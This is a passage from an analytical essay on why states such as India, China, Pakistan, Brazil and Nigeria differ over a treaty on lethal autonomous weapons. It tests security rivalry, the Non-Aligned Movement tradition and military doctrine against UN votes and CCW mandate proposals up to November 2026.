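Several African governments that use armed drones also call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Nigeria has bought drones from China and Türkiye for its war against jihadist groups and bandits. In December 2023 a Nigerian army drone killed at least 85 civilians at a religious gathering in Kaduna State, which the army had mistaken for militants. Three years later Nigeria co-sponsored the General Assembly resolution that called for negotiations. Nigeria's drone use is consistent with its support for negotiations, because operators chose the target in Kaduna and the rules under discussion mainly concern weapons that select targets without an operator.

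Algeria has the largest military budget in Africa and broke off relations with Morocco in 2021. In April 2025 it shot down a Malian army drone near its border with Mali. Algeria still spoke repeatedly at the New York consultations the following month, although its support for a ban should have weakened if threats make states more reluctant to accept one. It might expect to gain from limits, since Morocco buys advanced drones from Israel, but it has not given that reason and called for a ban long before those purchases.

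Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso offer a closer comparison because all three fight jihadist groups and all three received the same Turkish drone, the Bayraktar TB2, in 2022. Yet only Mali and Niger opposed the 2023 resolution in committee, and Niger abstained when the full Assembly voted seven weeks later. Neither threats nor arsenals can explain these differences, or why Mali and Niger both voted yes in 2024, when their enemies and drones had not changed.

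In Sudan, the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have fought since April 2023, and both use imported drones. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) quotes a UN report that drone attacks over one weekend killed at least 19 people, ten of them children, in three states. He also cites a Sudanese official who said a single attack killed more than 150 people. Deen treats drones as autonomous weapons, but these accounts don't show that the drones selected their own targets.

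The war gives Sudan's government reason to oppose limits, because its army needs every weapon it can get, and reason to support them, because weapons supplied by other countries harm its civilians. Sudan voted for the 2024 resolution, which did not require it to decide for or against limits.

A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces aligned with Libya's government had used a Turkish loitering munition, the Kargu-2, which could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that it had killed anyone in that mode. Libya makes no such weapon, so counting only what states can build would leave out one of the first places where an autonomous attack may have happened. The explanation should also include importers, and a ban on transfers would affect them as much as a ban on production.

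### Too few cases

With so few cases, a defender of the security explanation could make it fit nearly any set of votes through choices that are each defensible. Pakistan contradicts the prediction if its local production makes it able to build autonomous weapons, but not if it counts mainly as an importer. India is ahead of one rival and behind the other, so the prediction for India depends on which rival is compared. A defender could also take India's no vote in 2023 as proof of resistance and dismiss its yes vote in 2025 as committing India to little.

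A better test would classify every UN member's rivals and weapons programmes first, then look at its votes on the paragraph about future negotiations rather than on the whole text. Ondřej Rosendorf, who has studied what predicts support for a ban, concluded that states' differing preferences would make it "exceedingly difficult" to bring in Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States if campaigners insisted on a prohibition, according to posts collected by Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research. All four have advanced arms industries and armed rivals, which fits the security explanation. But a correlation across many states can't show why a particular government voted as it did. Cabinet papers or instructions to delegations could show this, but governments rarely publish them.

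Changes in one state's position over time are more informative than a comparison of states at a single moment, and so far they count against rivalry and arsenals as the explanation. Argentina turned against the paragraph on negotiations in 2025, although it had no new rival. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania moved from abstention to support that same year, while Russia's war in Ukraine continued nearby.

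Pakistan's Turkish contract will provide another test of the theory of relative advantage over the next three years. Vayu Aerospace's *The Loitering Munitions of South Asia* (2026) notes that cheap loitering munitions can now roughly match strikes that once needed a cruise missile costing millions. If Pakistan learns to produce them in large numbers, it may stop expecting to lose a race with India. If the theory is right, Pakistan should then lose interest in a ban or start asking for exceptions. If it keeps asking for the strict rules it proposed in 2023, it must have other reasons for wanting them.

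## Does the non-aligned tradition explain the positions?

Diplomatic history might explain why India stopped voting no, and why Brazil, which has no armed rival, asks for a protocol just as Pakistan does. Rivalry and arsenals can't explain either. India, Pakistan and nearly every African state belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, and China and Brazil attend its meetings as observers. If the Movement's tradition shapes policy, members should be closer to its joint position than non-members.

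India, Egypt, Yugoslavia and other states founded the Non-Aligned Movement in Belgrade in 1961. They refused to join the American or the Soviet bloc and insisted that small states had the same sovereign rights as large ones. Many had only recently become independent and distrusted rules that the great powers wrote for everyone else. In arms control, they worried that states with a powerful weapon would keep it and forbid others to acquire it.

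### The nuclear precedent

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty confirmed that worry. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members give up nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges all members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. India had wanted the nuclear powers to accept comparable duties and refused to sign. Nigeria and many other non-aligned states joined, but have complained ever since that the five kept their weapons.

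In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on limits to what they sell. Exporters later set up similar groups for chemicals, missile parts and conventional arms. To governments outside these groups, the countries that already had a technology seemed to be deciding who else could have it.

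These complaints are still central to the Non-Aligned Movement's diplomacy. A Ugandan diplomat read the Movement's *Statement by Delegation of the Republic of Uganda* (2025) to the First Committee that October. More than thirty of its 73 paragraphs deal with nuclear weapons or nuclear energy. One objects to "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries. Only one deals with autonomous weapons.

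The nuclear precedent should make a government want an early ban on autonomous weapons. No treaty yet recognizes any state as a legitimate owner of these weapons, so a ban adopted now would bind the leading states as well as everyone else. If governments wait, the leading states will build large arsenals and may then propose a treaty that lets them keep what they have. Pakistan's demand for a treaty follows this logic, but India's request for more time does not.

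India could reply that a treaty's rules for weapons that remain legal might create a new inequality. If armies had to test an autonomous weapon extensively before using it, rich states could meet the standard and poorer ones might not. But that is a reason for India to bargain over the text in negotiations.

### What the Movement has asked for

The Non-Aligned Movement took several years to reach a joint position on autonomous weapons. *Norm-making and the Global South* (Bode 2019) finds that notable early statements by developing countries, such as India's in 2014, dealt with the Movement's traditional concerns: political independence, territorial integrity and sovereignty. The Movement made its first joint statement in November 2017, when it urged the CCW's parties to move towards a negotiating mandate and a preventive ban. Pakistan and Egypt had called for a ban years earlier, so the Movement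 was adopting a position some of its members already held. An Indian diplomat was chairing the expert group when the Movement made its statement.

Venezuela spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement twice at the 2021 review conference, and India spoke separately both times, according to Reaching Critical Will. A year later, the Movement told the CCW's parties that there was "an urgent need to pursue a legally binding instrument under the Convention" (Non-Aligned Movement, 2022). It wanted the expert group's next mandate to focus on an instrument that would contain both prohibitions and regulations and ensure meaningful human control. It added that political declarations, codes of conduct and national weapons reviews could not replace such an instrument.

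The Non-Aligned Movement (2024) repeated most of this word for word two years later, in a document that still carried the heading of the 2023 meeting. Reusing text is normal in multilateral diplomacy, and it saves work for delegations with little time. *Strained missions*, a study based on interviews with diplomats, finds that many small states in the Global South have struggled to take part in the expert group because they lack staff and expertise. A joint statement lets such a state take a position without drafting one, so a member may have given the wording very little thought.

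In its 2025 statement in New York, the Non-Aligned Movement as a whole said only that autonomous weapons raise questions that governments should thoroughly examine. The call for a binding instrument came only from the members that are also parties to the CCW. This distinction may be purely legal, since Egypt, Nigeria and Indonesia are outside the convention, but it makes the Movement's support for a treaty look broader in Geneva than in New York.

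The Movement's priorities changed little in 2026. At that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it repeated that nuclear disarmament was its highest priority (Kiva, 2026, *NAM warns world slipping into deeper danger of nuclear weapons*). It did not get the negotiating mandate it had been requesting on autonomous weapons, an outcome that Stanciuc (2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*) attributes to Russia.

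### A right to arms and a call to limit them

In the same statements, the Movement affirms the "sovereign right" of states to acquire, manufacture, export, import and keep conventional arms for their defence. Autonomous weapons are conventional arms unless they carry a nuclear, chemical or biological warhead. Members can therefore cite different paragraphs of these statements to support or resist a treaty.

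The Non-Aligned Movement's position on conventional arms offers a way to reconcile letting poor countries keep simple weapons, such as rifles and mines, with restricting autonomous weapons early. In 2022 and 2024 the Movement accused leading arms producers of "double standards" for trying to restrict small arms and other simple weapons while modernising and selling advanced ones. It wanted states to prioritise limiting the most sophisticated and destructive conventional weapons.

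Cuba comes close to this position. In September 2026 it told the CCW's preparatory committee that it would not move from the original mine protocol to the stricter amended one, citing the defence of its territory. According to the United Nations transcript, it then called for immediate negotiations on an instrument to ban lethal autonomous weapons. India also keeps its mines, but it does not ask for a ban on the more advanced weapon, so this distinction can't explain India's position.

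The Movement leaves its members room to differ on a treaty, as three speeches to the First Committee on 24 October 2025 show (United Nations, *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting*, 2025). Algeria, Malaysia and Singapore all endorsed a joint statement by the Movement before giving their own views. Algeria said a binding instrument could not wait any longer, and also stressed the sovereign right to acquire arms. Neither Malaysia nor Singapore asked for a treaty. Malaysia welcomed the discussions on autonomous weapons and offered to work with everyone, and Singapore called the expert group the appropriate forum for practical discussions.

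### India inside the Movement, China outside it

India is a founding member of the Non-Aligned Movement and a party to the CCW, so the Movement formally spoke for it in 2022 and 2024. Yet India has called a binding instrument premature, and in 2025 it abstained on a non-binding reference to future negotiations. The 2024 statement records no Indian reservation. The Movement's working rules define consensus as substantial agreement, not unanimity, so India could let the text pass without adopting it as policy.

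Other members have departed further from the joint position. Belarus, which belongs to both the Movement and the CCW, voted against the General Assembly's resolution in committee in 2023 and 2025. North Korea also voted no in 2025, while Burundi, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained. Most members voted yes, but so did most other countries.

The tradition also does not easily explain the timing of India's votes. Between 2022 and 2024, India remained a member of the Movement and the Movement's request hardly changed, but India opposed the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and then abstained on the second.

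China's case is different because it benefited from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did more than any other treaty to form the non-aligned tradition. China denounced the treaty for years before joining in 1992, but the treaty recognises it as one of the five nuclear-weapon states. China also has far larger forces than almost any member of the Non-Aligned Movement. If governments banned autonomous weapons after the leading powers had built them and let those powers keep their arsenals, China would probably keep its own.

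China is not a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, but it has old ties to the non-aligned states. Before the Movement existed, China agreed principles of peaceful coexistence with India in 1954 and attended the Bandung conference of Asian and African countries in 1955. Today it joins some of the Movement's statements. In March 2026, for instance, the Non-Aligned Movement (2026) addressed the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons on behalf of its members and China. This cooperation helps China present itself as a partner of developing countries, but China has not voted with most of them on autonomous weapons.

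### How seven states treated earlier treaties

If non-alignment determined how governments treat arms control, members should have made similar choices about earlier weapons treaties. The following table compares seven states' decisions on five of those treaties.

| State | Place in the Movement | Landmine ban (1997) | Cluster munitions ban (2008) | Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | CCW amended mine protocol (1996) | Nuclear ban (2017) |
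|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Founding member | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| China | Observer | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pakistan | Member since 1979 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Observer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Signed, not ratified |
| South Africa | Member since 1994 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nigeria | Member since 1964 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Egypt | Founding member | No | No | No | No | No |

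Members of the Non-Aligned Movement range from Egypt, which has joined none of the five treaties, to South Africa, which has joined all of them. India, a founder like Egypt, has joined one. Brazil, an observer, has joined more than India, Pakistan and Egypt combined.

India and Pakistan both belong to the Movement, although Pakistan spent years in two American-led alliances before it joined. Neither has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In October 2025 they cast the only two votes against one paragraph of a Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament, according to the United Nations, and both opposed two paragraphs of an Egyptian text on nuclear proliferation in the Middle East. Yet they voted on opposite sides when the resolution on autonomous weapons first came up in 2023, a difference that their shared history with the nuclear treaty can't explain.

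The nuclear ban is the treaty in the table most closely connected with the tradition. Bode describes it as an outlet for non-nuclear states' frustration with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and counts 98 states of the Global South among the 122 that voted to adopt it. South Africa was among the governments that worked with campaigners to bring it about. But India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, stayed away from the negotiations, and Egypt voted for the treaty but has not signed it. So even this treaty attracted mainly states that had no nuclear weapons to give up.

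South Africa might be the exception, a state that follows the non-aligned tradition even when that restricts its own forces. It dismantled its nuclear weapons before the end of apartheid, joined the Non-Aligned Movement in 1994 and then accepted treaties covering several weapons its own industry had made. But it faces no hostile neighbour, so its security interests would lead to the same choices.

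### India's reasons on mines and the arms trade

India's abstention on the landmine resolution in November 2025 is a useful parallel to its vote on autonomous weapons because India explained both on the same occasion. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN began by saying that India shares the aim of ridding the world of these mines and intends to give up its own eventually.

India cited the needs of states with long borders and the lack of cheap alternatives to landmines that could defend them equally well. Meanwhile, it follows the CCW's amended mine protocol, which restricts mines without banning them. It has stopped making mines that detectors can't find, made its existing ones detectable, and suspended exports. It also attends meetings of the landmine treaty as an observer.

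India's argument on autonomous weapons has nearly the same structure. India accepts that people must remain responsible for the use of force, points to differing "security realities", asks for more time, and prefers the CCW to any other forum. It also cites a domestic measure, its framework for trustworthy military AI.

India has accepted binding duties on mines and described the kind of technology that would let it go further, but it has done neither on autonomous weapons. If the parallel with mines holds, India would be more likely to accept a CCW protocol that restricts autonomous weapons, and perhaps gives armies years to adapt, than one that bans the types it wants to keep.

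Nothing in India's explanation on mines is distinctively non-aligned. A government can conclude that a weapon is useful on its border without drawing on the Movement's history. India's explanation doesn't mention blocs or unequal treaties, and the United States used a similar argument while leading NATO. In 1998 the Clinton administration said it would join the landmine ban by 2006 if it found suitable alternatives.

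India's reasoning on the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for exports of conventional arms, has changed. When the General Assembly adopted the treaty in 2013, India abstained and objected that exporting states could use it against importing ones, a typical non-aligned complaint. In 2025 India abstained on a resolution about the treaty but argued more like an exporter. It said that it shared the treaty's objectives, that its national export controls already met them, and that it reported every year to the UN on the same categories of arms.

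India also cited its participation in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 mostly Western states that coordinate controls on exports of arms and related technology. India joined in 2017, after decades of criticising such groups. Between 2013 and 2025, India changed its justification for staying outside the Arms Trade Treaty, but not the decision itself. In this case at least, India seems to have used the non-aligned tradition to justify a choice it had other reasons to make, and it stopped doing so when the argument no longer suited its position as a growing arms exporter.

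### Access to technology and the choice of forum

The non-aligned tradition has had a clearer influence on demands for access to technology. In 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement told the First Committee that no measure on military AI should undermine the "inalienable right" of states to benefit from AI for peaceful purposes. The phrase comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty's article on nuclear energy. In September 2026 India similarly asked that any framework for autonomous weapons not impede "legitimate research, development and peaceful use", according to the United Nations transcript. China and Brazil have raised the same concern.

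India's concern is based on experience, because exporters restricted its access to nuclear technology for more than thirty years. But the demand is compatible with almost any position on a treaty. Brazil combines it with a call for a binding protocol, China with a very narrow ban, and India with a request for more deliberation. The demand explains what these governments want in a treaty better than it explains whether they want one.

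The tradition is less clearly connected to the choice of forum. The Movement wants governments to discuss military AI within the United Nations, with all states taking part "on equal footing". That fits India's suspicion of the smaller REAIM summits, but it fits India's preference for the CCW over the General Assembly much less well. Every member of the Movement that belongs to the UN can vote in the General Assembly, but Egypt, Nigeria, Indonesia and Malaysia have no vote in the CCW. If equal participation were India's main concern, it should have welcomed the New York consultations. The CCW's consensus rule is a likelier reason for its preference, which Russia, Israel and the United States share.

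Scholars disagree about how far it makes sense to treat developing countries as a group in these talks. Bode argues that these countries are helping to make international norms, and that researchers have wrongly cast them as recipients of rules written in the West. The number of Global South states making formal contributions to the CCW talks doubled between 2014 and 2018, and the number of speakers supporting a ban rose from five to eighteen, nearly all of them from the Global South. These figures show that developing countries were active in the talks and often favoured a ban, but not that a common tradition was the reason.

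Bode's account of the states' methods is another reason to doubt that the non-aligned tradition explains their positions. They used an established UN forum and worked closely with campaign groups, much as small Western states had done on landmines and cluster munitions. Their early speeches focused on sovereignty, but they increasingly stressed humanitarian law and meaningful human control, a concept that came from the British campaign group Article 36.

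Critics object to the category "Global South" itself. In *Non Western Thought in Negotiations on Killer Robots*, an interview published by the Pakistani legal research institute RSIL, the interviewee complains that scholars often use the term to lump states together as opponents of the United States and a few European countries. The interviewer had just applied it to Türkiye, a NATO member. In the Arms Control Association's *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, Alexander Hoppenbrouwers notes that Türkiye argues against new law on autonomous weapons and that a Turkish company makes the Kargu attack drone. A 2024 summary with the same title from VCDNP, a Vienna research centre, contrasts the article's focus on divisions among these states with the common assumption that they should all want restrictions because they are behind in technology.

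The critics' point applies even more to the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members have agreed on joint statements but still vote differently. Bode's argument still holds if it is about particular governments, such as Pakistan, Brazil and Sierra Leone, that have proposed rules and gathered support for them. Brazil, which has never joined the Movement, has done as much of this work as any member.

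## Does military doctrine explain the positions?

Doctrine is a force's official teaching on how it will fight. Two armies can have the same loitering munition but train their officers to use it differently. One might let a junior commander launch it at any radar in a wide area, while the other might require a general to approve each target.

If doctrine explains the positions, a government will resist limits on the ways its forces plan to use autonomous weapons and accept limits on other uses. Doctrine might then explain details that rivalry and the non-aligned tradition don't, such as why China defines its ban so narrowly and why India talks about human judgement.

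### China's "intelligentised" warfare

The Chinese military describes modern war as developing in stages. Mechanised forces rely on vehicles and guns, "informatised" forces link them through networks, and "intelligentised" forces also use AI to find targets, plan operations and control unmanned weapons. In its 2019 defence white paper, China wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In 2022 Xi Jinping promised the Communist Party's congress that China would develop unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities faster.

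In a 2021 essay, Wu Mingxi, a researcher in China's state arms industry, described three stages of human control over unmanned combat. In the first, people control the weapons throughout. In the second, they step in only at important moments. In the third, they write the rules beforehand and the machines carry out the operation. The essay isn't official doctrine, but it shows that a Chinese specialist could openly describe a future in which people hardly intervene during an attack.

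The party also insists on "absolute leadership" over the armed forces. For about a decade, the military press has complained about officers who can't judge a situation or make decisions on their own. Leaders with that worry may like AI because it could carry out a headquarters plan without relying on a junior officer's judgement, but they have much less reason to like a weapon that changes its own behaviour in ways headquarters didn't expect.

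China's proposed ban fits both concerns. It would outlaw a weapon only if, among other things, nobody can stop it and it learns beyond human expectations. A swarm that attacks under an operator's supervision would remain legal. At the 2026 REAIM summit, the Chinese diplomat Li Chijiang said that weapon systems must always remain under human control, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Even in Wu's last stage, China could claim to meet that standard because people would have written the rules.

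However, almost any army would reject a weapon it can't stop, so China's rejection of such weapons is little evidence that its own doctrine shaped its position. Its plans for electronic warfare are better evidence. Chinese planners expect to attack an enemy's networks and to have their own attacked. A swarm that stops whenever it loses contact with its operator would be of little use in such a war, so they have a reason to want weapons that can continue on their own. China's proposed ban would allow these too, as long as they search for particular targets.

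The timing also supports the doctrine explanation. In October 2017 Xi told the party congress to speed up development of an "intelligent" military, and six months later China introduced its narrow definition. But China also flew one of its first large drone swarms in 2017, so the dates can't show whether the new doctrine or the new technology mattered more.

Neither would explain why China abstained on the General Assembly's resolutions, since none of them restricted a swarm of any kind.

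### India's framework and India's wording

India published its joint armed forces doctrine in April 2017. It mainly covers how the three services plan and fight together, and it addresses punitive strikes much more directly than it does weapons that select their own targets. India's most relevant text on AI is a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI, which General Anil Chauhan, the chief of defence staff, launched in October 2024. It gives developers and evaluators criteria for testing a system before the armed forces rely on it.

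In February 2026, India called human judgement and oversight "essential" and then described the framework's five principles, which do not include human judgement. India's wording is closer to the expert group's draft from two months earlier, which referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". I think India's diplomats took the wording from the Geneva talks. The armed forces may agree with it, but there is little sign that it came from them.

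India's recent conduct suggests what a position based on military doctrine might look like. After striking Pakistan on 7 May 2025, the government called its actions "focused, measured and non-escalatory". Prime Minister Narendra Modi then announced that India would answer future terrorist attacks with force and would not yield to "nuclear blackmail". A government that plans to strike a nuclear-armed neighbour and keep the fighting limited needs to hit only the buildings it has chosen, which gives it a good reason to have people approve each target.

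The reason for requiring human approval is weaker for air-defence radars, which may switch on for only a few minutes. An army that wants to destroy them has more use for a weapon like the Harpy, which can wait and attack by itself. If doctrine guided India's diplomacy, India might accept a rule that a human must approve attacks on buildings and ask for an exception for radars, but its diplomats have not proposed this distinction.

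Military interests may have had more influence on India's position on human rights law. When it explained its vote on the 2025 resolution on military AI, India (2025) said that human rights law places no duties on it during armed conflict, whether or not its forces use AI. This went further than its explanation on autonomous weapons, where it objected only that the committee was the wrong place to discuss human rights law. The armed forces have a stake in which rules soldiers must follow, but government lawyers could have reached the same position without consulting military doctrine.

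### Pakistan below the nuclear threshold

Pakistan publishes little doctrine, so outsiders rely mostly on speeches by serving and retired officials. Its best-known idea is "full-spectrum deterrence", the threat to use nuclear weapons even against a limited conventional invasion. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, to make that threat believable. General Khalid Kidwai, who for more than a decade ran the body that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, has also described a policy of "quid pro quo plus", under which Pakistan would answer a limited Indian attack with a slightly stronger one.

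Such a policy is safe only if each side can tell what the other has done and has time to stop. Autonomous weapons could make the other side's actions harder to identify and leave less time to stop. They could also threaten Pakistan's nuclear missiles, which are on mobile launchers. An attacker could send autonomous weapons to search an area for a launcher, and Pakistan might then fear losing its missiles early in a crisis. A ban on these weapons would therefore protect the deterrence that Pakistan's doctrine depends on.

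Defence Minister Khawaja Asif made part of this argument at the UN Security Council in September 2025. According to Dawn, he called for a ban on military applications of AI "without meaningful human control". He also complained that one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another during the fighting that May.

The argument should apply to China too, since it also relies heavily on mobile missiles. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so its missiles must survive an attack before it can use them. Yet its proposed ban would still allow most weapons capable of hunting these missiles. Fear for mobile launchers is therefore not enough to make a state want a broad ban.

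Pakistan's position does not seem to have begun with deterrence either. In 2013 its delegate spoke about drones and one-sided killing, and the arguments about pre-emptive strikes came later. Doctrine probably gave Pakistan another reason to keep a position it already held.

Military doctrine could also give Pakistan a reason to change its mind about a ban. In August 2025 Pakistan announced a new army command for conventional missiles, which would give it more ways to answer India without using nuclear weapons. Cheap autonomous weapons could serve the same purpose. If Pakistani officers come to depend on them for a quick reply, a strict ban would interfere with the country's "quid pro quo plus" doctrine.

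### Brazil's defence strategy

Brazil is more open than the other three. The government published its first National Defence Strategy in 2008, and a 2010 law requires it to send Congress an updated version every four years. The original strategy organised the armed forces around monitoring, mobility and presence. The forces would watch the borders, the Amazon and the coast, and move quickly to wherever a problem appeared. Planners were to develop general capabilities rather than prepare for a particular enemy.

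Brazil has nearly 17,000 kilometres of land border, so this strategy requires many sensors and surveillance drones. Few of these need to select and attack targets on their own. Brazil can therefore accept strict limits on autonomous attack without giving up much of what its forces plan to do, as the doctrine explanation predicts.

The strategy also makes an independent arms industry a national goal and treats nuclear, cyber and space technology as sectors where Brazil should not depend on others. Brazil's diplomats similarly insist that new rules must not divide countries into "haves" and "have nots". Of the four countries, Brazil has the closest match between its doctrine and its negotiating language.

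Brazil's defence strategy focuses on surveillance and its foreign policy favours strict rules, but one need not have caused the other. Both may be possible because Brazil has no hostile neighbour. Its foreign ministry and navy also jointly organised the 2020 seminar on autonomous weapons, which suggests that diplomats and officers developed their views together.

### The vote on AI in nuclear command

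A 2025 resolution on nuclear weapons is a second test. Nuclear command, control and communications are the sensors, networks and procedures that leaders use to learn of an attack and send orders to their forces. AI could help by sorting early-warning data or suggesting responses, but it could also mislead leaders. The Arms Control Association reports that experts warn false or corrupted data could "poison" such a system and lead to a hasty launch.

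In July 2025, Mexico began consultations on the text that became the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces its four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. In the second, it urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrine confirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

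India, China and Pakistan abstained when the First Committee voted on the text on 31 October, although each already reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for its leaders. The committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, a result that the briefing book wrongly attributes to the committee.

| State | Who decides on nuclear use | Preamble paragraph 6 (risks from AI) | Operative paragraph 4 (discuss again in 2026) | Whole text in committee |
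|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Civilian political leadership | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| China | Central Military Commission | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| Brazil | No nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, sponsor |
| France | President | Against | Against | Against |
| United States | President | Against | Against | Against |

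India's 2003 nuclear doctrine allows only the civilian political leadership to authorise nuclear retaliation. India (2025) told the committee in October, nine days before abstaining, that humans would make the decision. China has agreed with the United States that humans should control nuclear use. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a report for the treaty's 2026 review conference, describes China's nuclear command as "highly centralized" and designed to carry out the Central Military Commission's orders exactly. Pakistan has urged every nuclear-armed state to commit to human control. If doctrine determined their votes, all three should have supported a text that asked for what they already do.

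A defender of the doctrine explanation could reply that the Assembly called for human control over the whole command system, not only over the decision to launch. Armed forces may want AI to do much of the work before leaders make that decision. China wrote in the same report that it is improving its early warning and its command and control. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, finds that Chinese discussions of AI emphasise both areas. India said that AI could have "positive effects" on nuclear command.

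That reply has some merit, but the Assembly did not ask anyone to keep AI out of these systems. The reply also can't explain the votes on operative paragraph 4, which only put the subject on the next year's agenda. India, China and Pakistan abstained even on that, though no military plan depends on what the General Assembly discusses. They may have wanted to keep nuclear command out of a forum where most states have no nuclear weapons. Russia came close to saying so in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), when it argued that such discussions should take place primarily among states that have nuclear weapons.

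Pakistan's split vote is harder to interpret. Pakistan supported the preamble paragraph on malfunction, exploitation and intrusion, which fits its worry about accidental escalation, but abstained on the text as a whole. It may have abstained because the Assembly asked "nuclear-weapon States" to publish their doctrine, a term that under the Non-Proliferation Treaty excludes both Pakistan and India.

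None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. Six of them voted against it, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had committed to human control in 2022. Australia, which voted yes, told the committee that the text supported the existing commitments of those three and China. Argentina and Burundi cast the other two votes against, and the Central African Republic joined them in the full Assembly, according to the United Nations.

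The abstentions also came from both Western and non-Western states. The United Nations record shows that all 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own abstained, including Germany and Canada, as did India, China and Pakistan. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, explained in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that it wanted more balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. India gave almost the same reason.

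India's other reasons repeat what it says about autonomous weapons. It asked for "further deliberation", noted that states do not share an understanding of key concepts, and warned against stigmatising a technology. Doctrine is unlikely to have produced the same arguments for both nuclear weapons and loitering munitions, because India's plans for the two have little in common. The arguments look more like standard language that Indian diplomats use for any new military technology.

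*Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) finds that the resolution and India's February 2026 statement both state that human judgement must remain central to nuclear decisions. That is right, but it makes the vote more puzzling, because India withheld its support despite agreeing with the main principle. India similarly supports rules on autonomous weapons without committing itself to a treaty.

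### How far to trust published doctrine

Armed forces keep much of their doctrine secret. In November 2020 China issued a trial outline for joint operations, which guides how its forces plan to fight, but did not publish the text. Foreign researchers have to work from textbooks, speeches and military newspapers, whose authors may be promoting their own ideas.

Governments also write public doctrine for particular audiences. China prepared its account of centralised nuclear command for an international conference, where it wanted to appear careful. Pakistani officials speak about full-spectrum deterrence partly to worry India, and stay vague about when they would use nuclear weapons. Neither source reliably shows what officers would do in a war.

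Diplomacy may even shape doctrine. If India or China publishes a nuclear doctrine using wording that the General Assembly requested, researchers could easily mistake the doctrine for the source of that country's position.

The link between military doctrine and diplomatic position is clearer for the United States. In 2012, two years before the CCW talks began, its defence department issued a directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats later used the same phrase in Geneva, so the wording plainly came from the military. India, China, Pakistan and Brazil do not appear to have published anything comparable on autonomous weapons.

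Military exercises could provide better evidence than another policy document. If Chinese crews practised letting their swarms keep attacking after losing contact, or if India required a senior officer to approve every Harpy launch, outsiders would learn which limits each force could accept.

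## What the hedging means for binding limits

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what should follow the elements they had agreed in September. Most governments that took a position wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. The meeting instead led to two more years of drafting, with no decision on whether the result will be legally binding. Because the United States and Russia openly opposed a binding mandate, India and China did not need to prevent one. Their hedging could matter much more in 2028, when the expert group has to recommend a legal form.

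### Four plans for the next mandate

Brazil and six other states wanted twenty-five days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. In a paper dated 13 November, they argued that governments should settle their remaining disagreements through negotiation rather than another round of discussion.

Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, proposed a slower version on 23 October. His draft allowed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a "draft protocol" due in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The word "protocol" was a bold choice because a committee chair normally looks for a text that everyone can accept.

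France and Germany wanted a mandate to work on a future instrument but left its legal form open. According to the United Nations transcript, France told the preparatory committee in September that this could be a negotiating mandate, and that it would work with everyone on a version that could win consensus. France and Germany had also circulated a list of options with Belgium and Singapore, from renewing the old mandate to calling a conference by majority under Article 8 of the CCW.

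The United States proposed a non-binding document in a paper of 4 November. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, the United States argued that governments could revise such a document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. The United States also said nobody had shown that these weapons needed new legal limits.

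The argument about speed is weaker than it sounds. The American plan would have produced a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers entered into force less than three years after it was adopted, so a protocol drafted in 2027 could become law at about the time the American document was ready.

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
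|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil and six others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's committee chair | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

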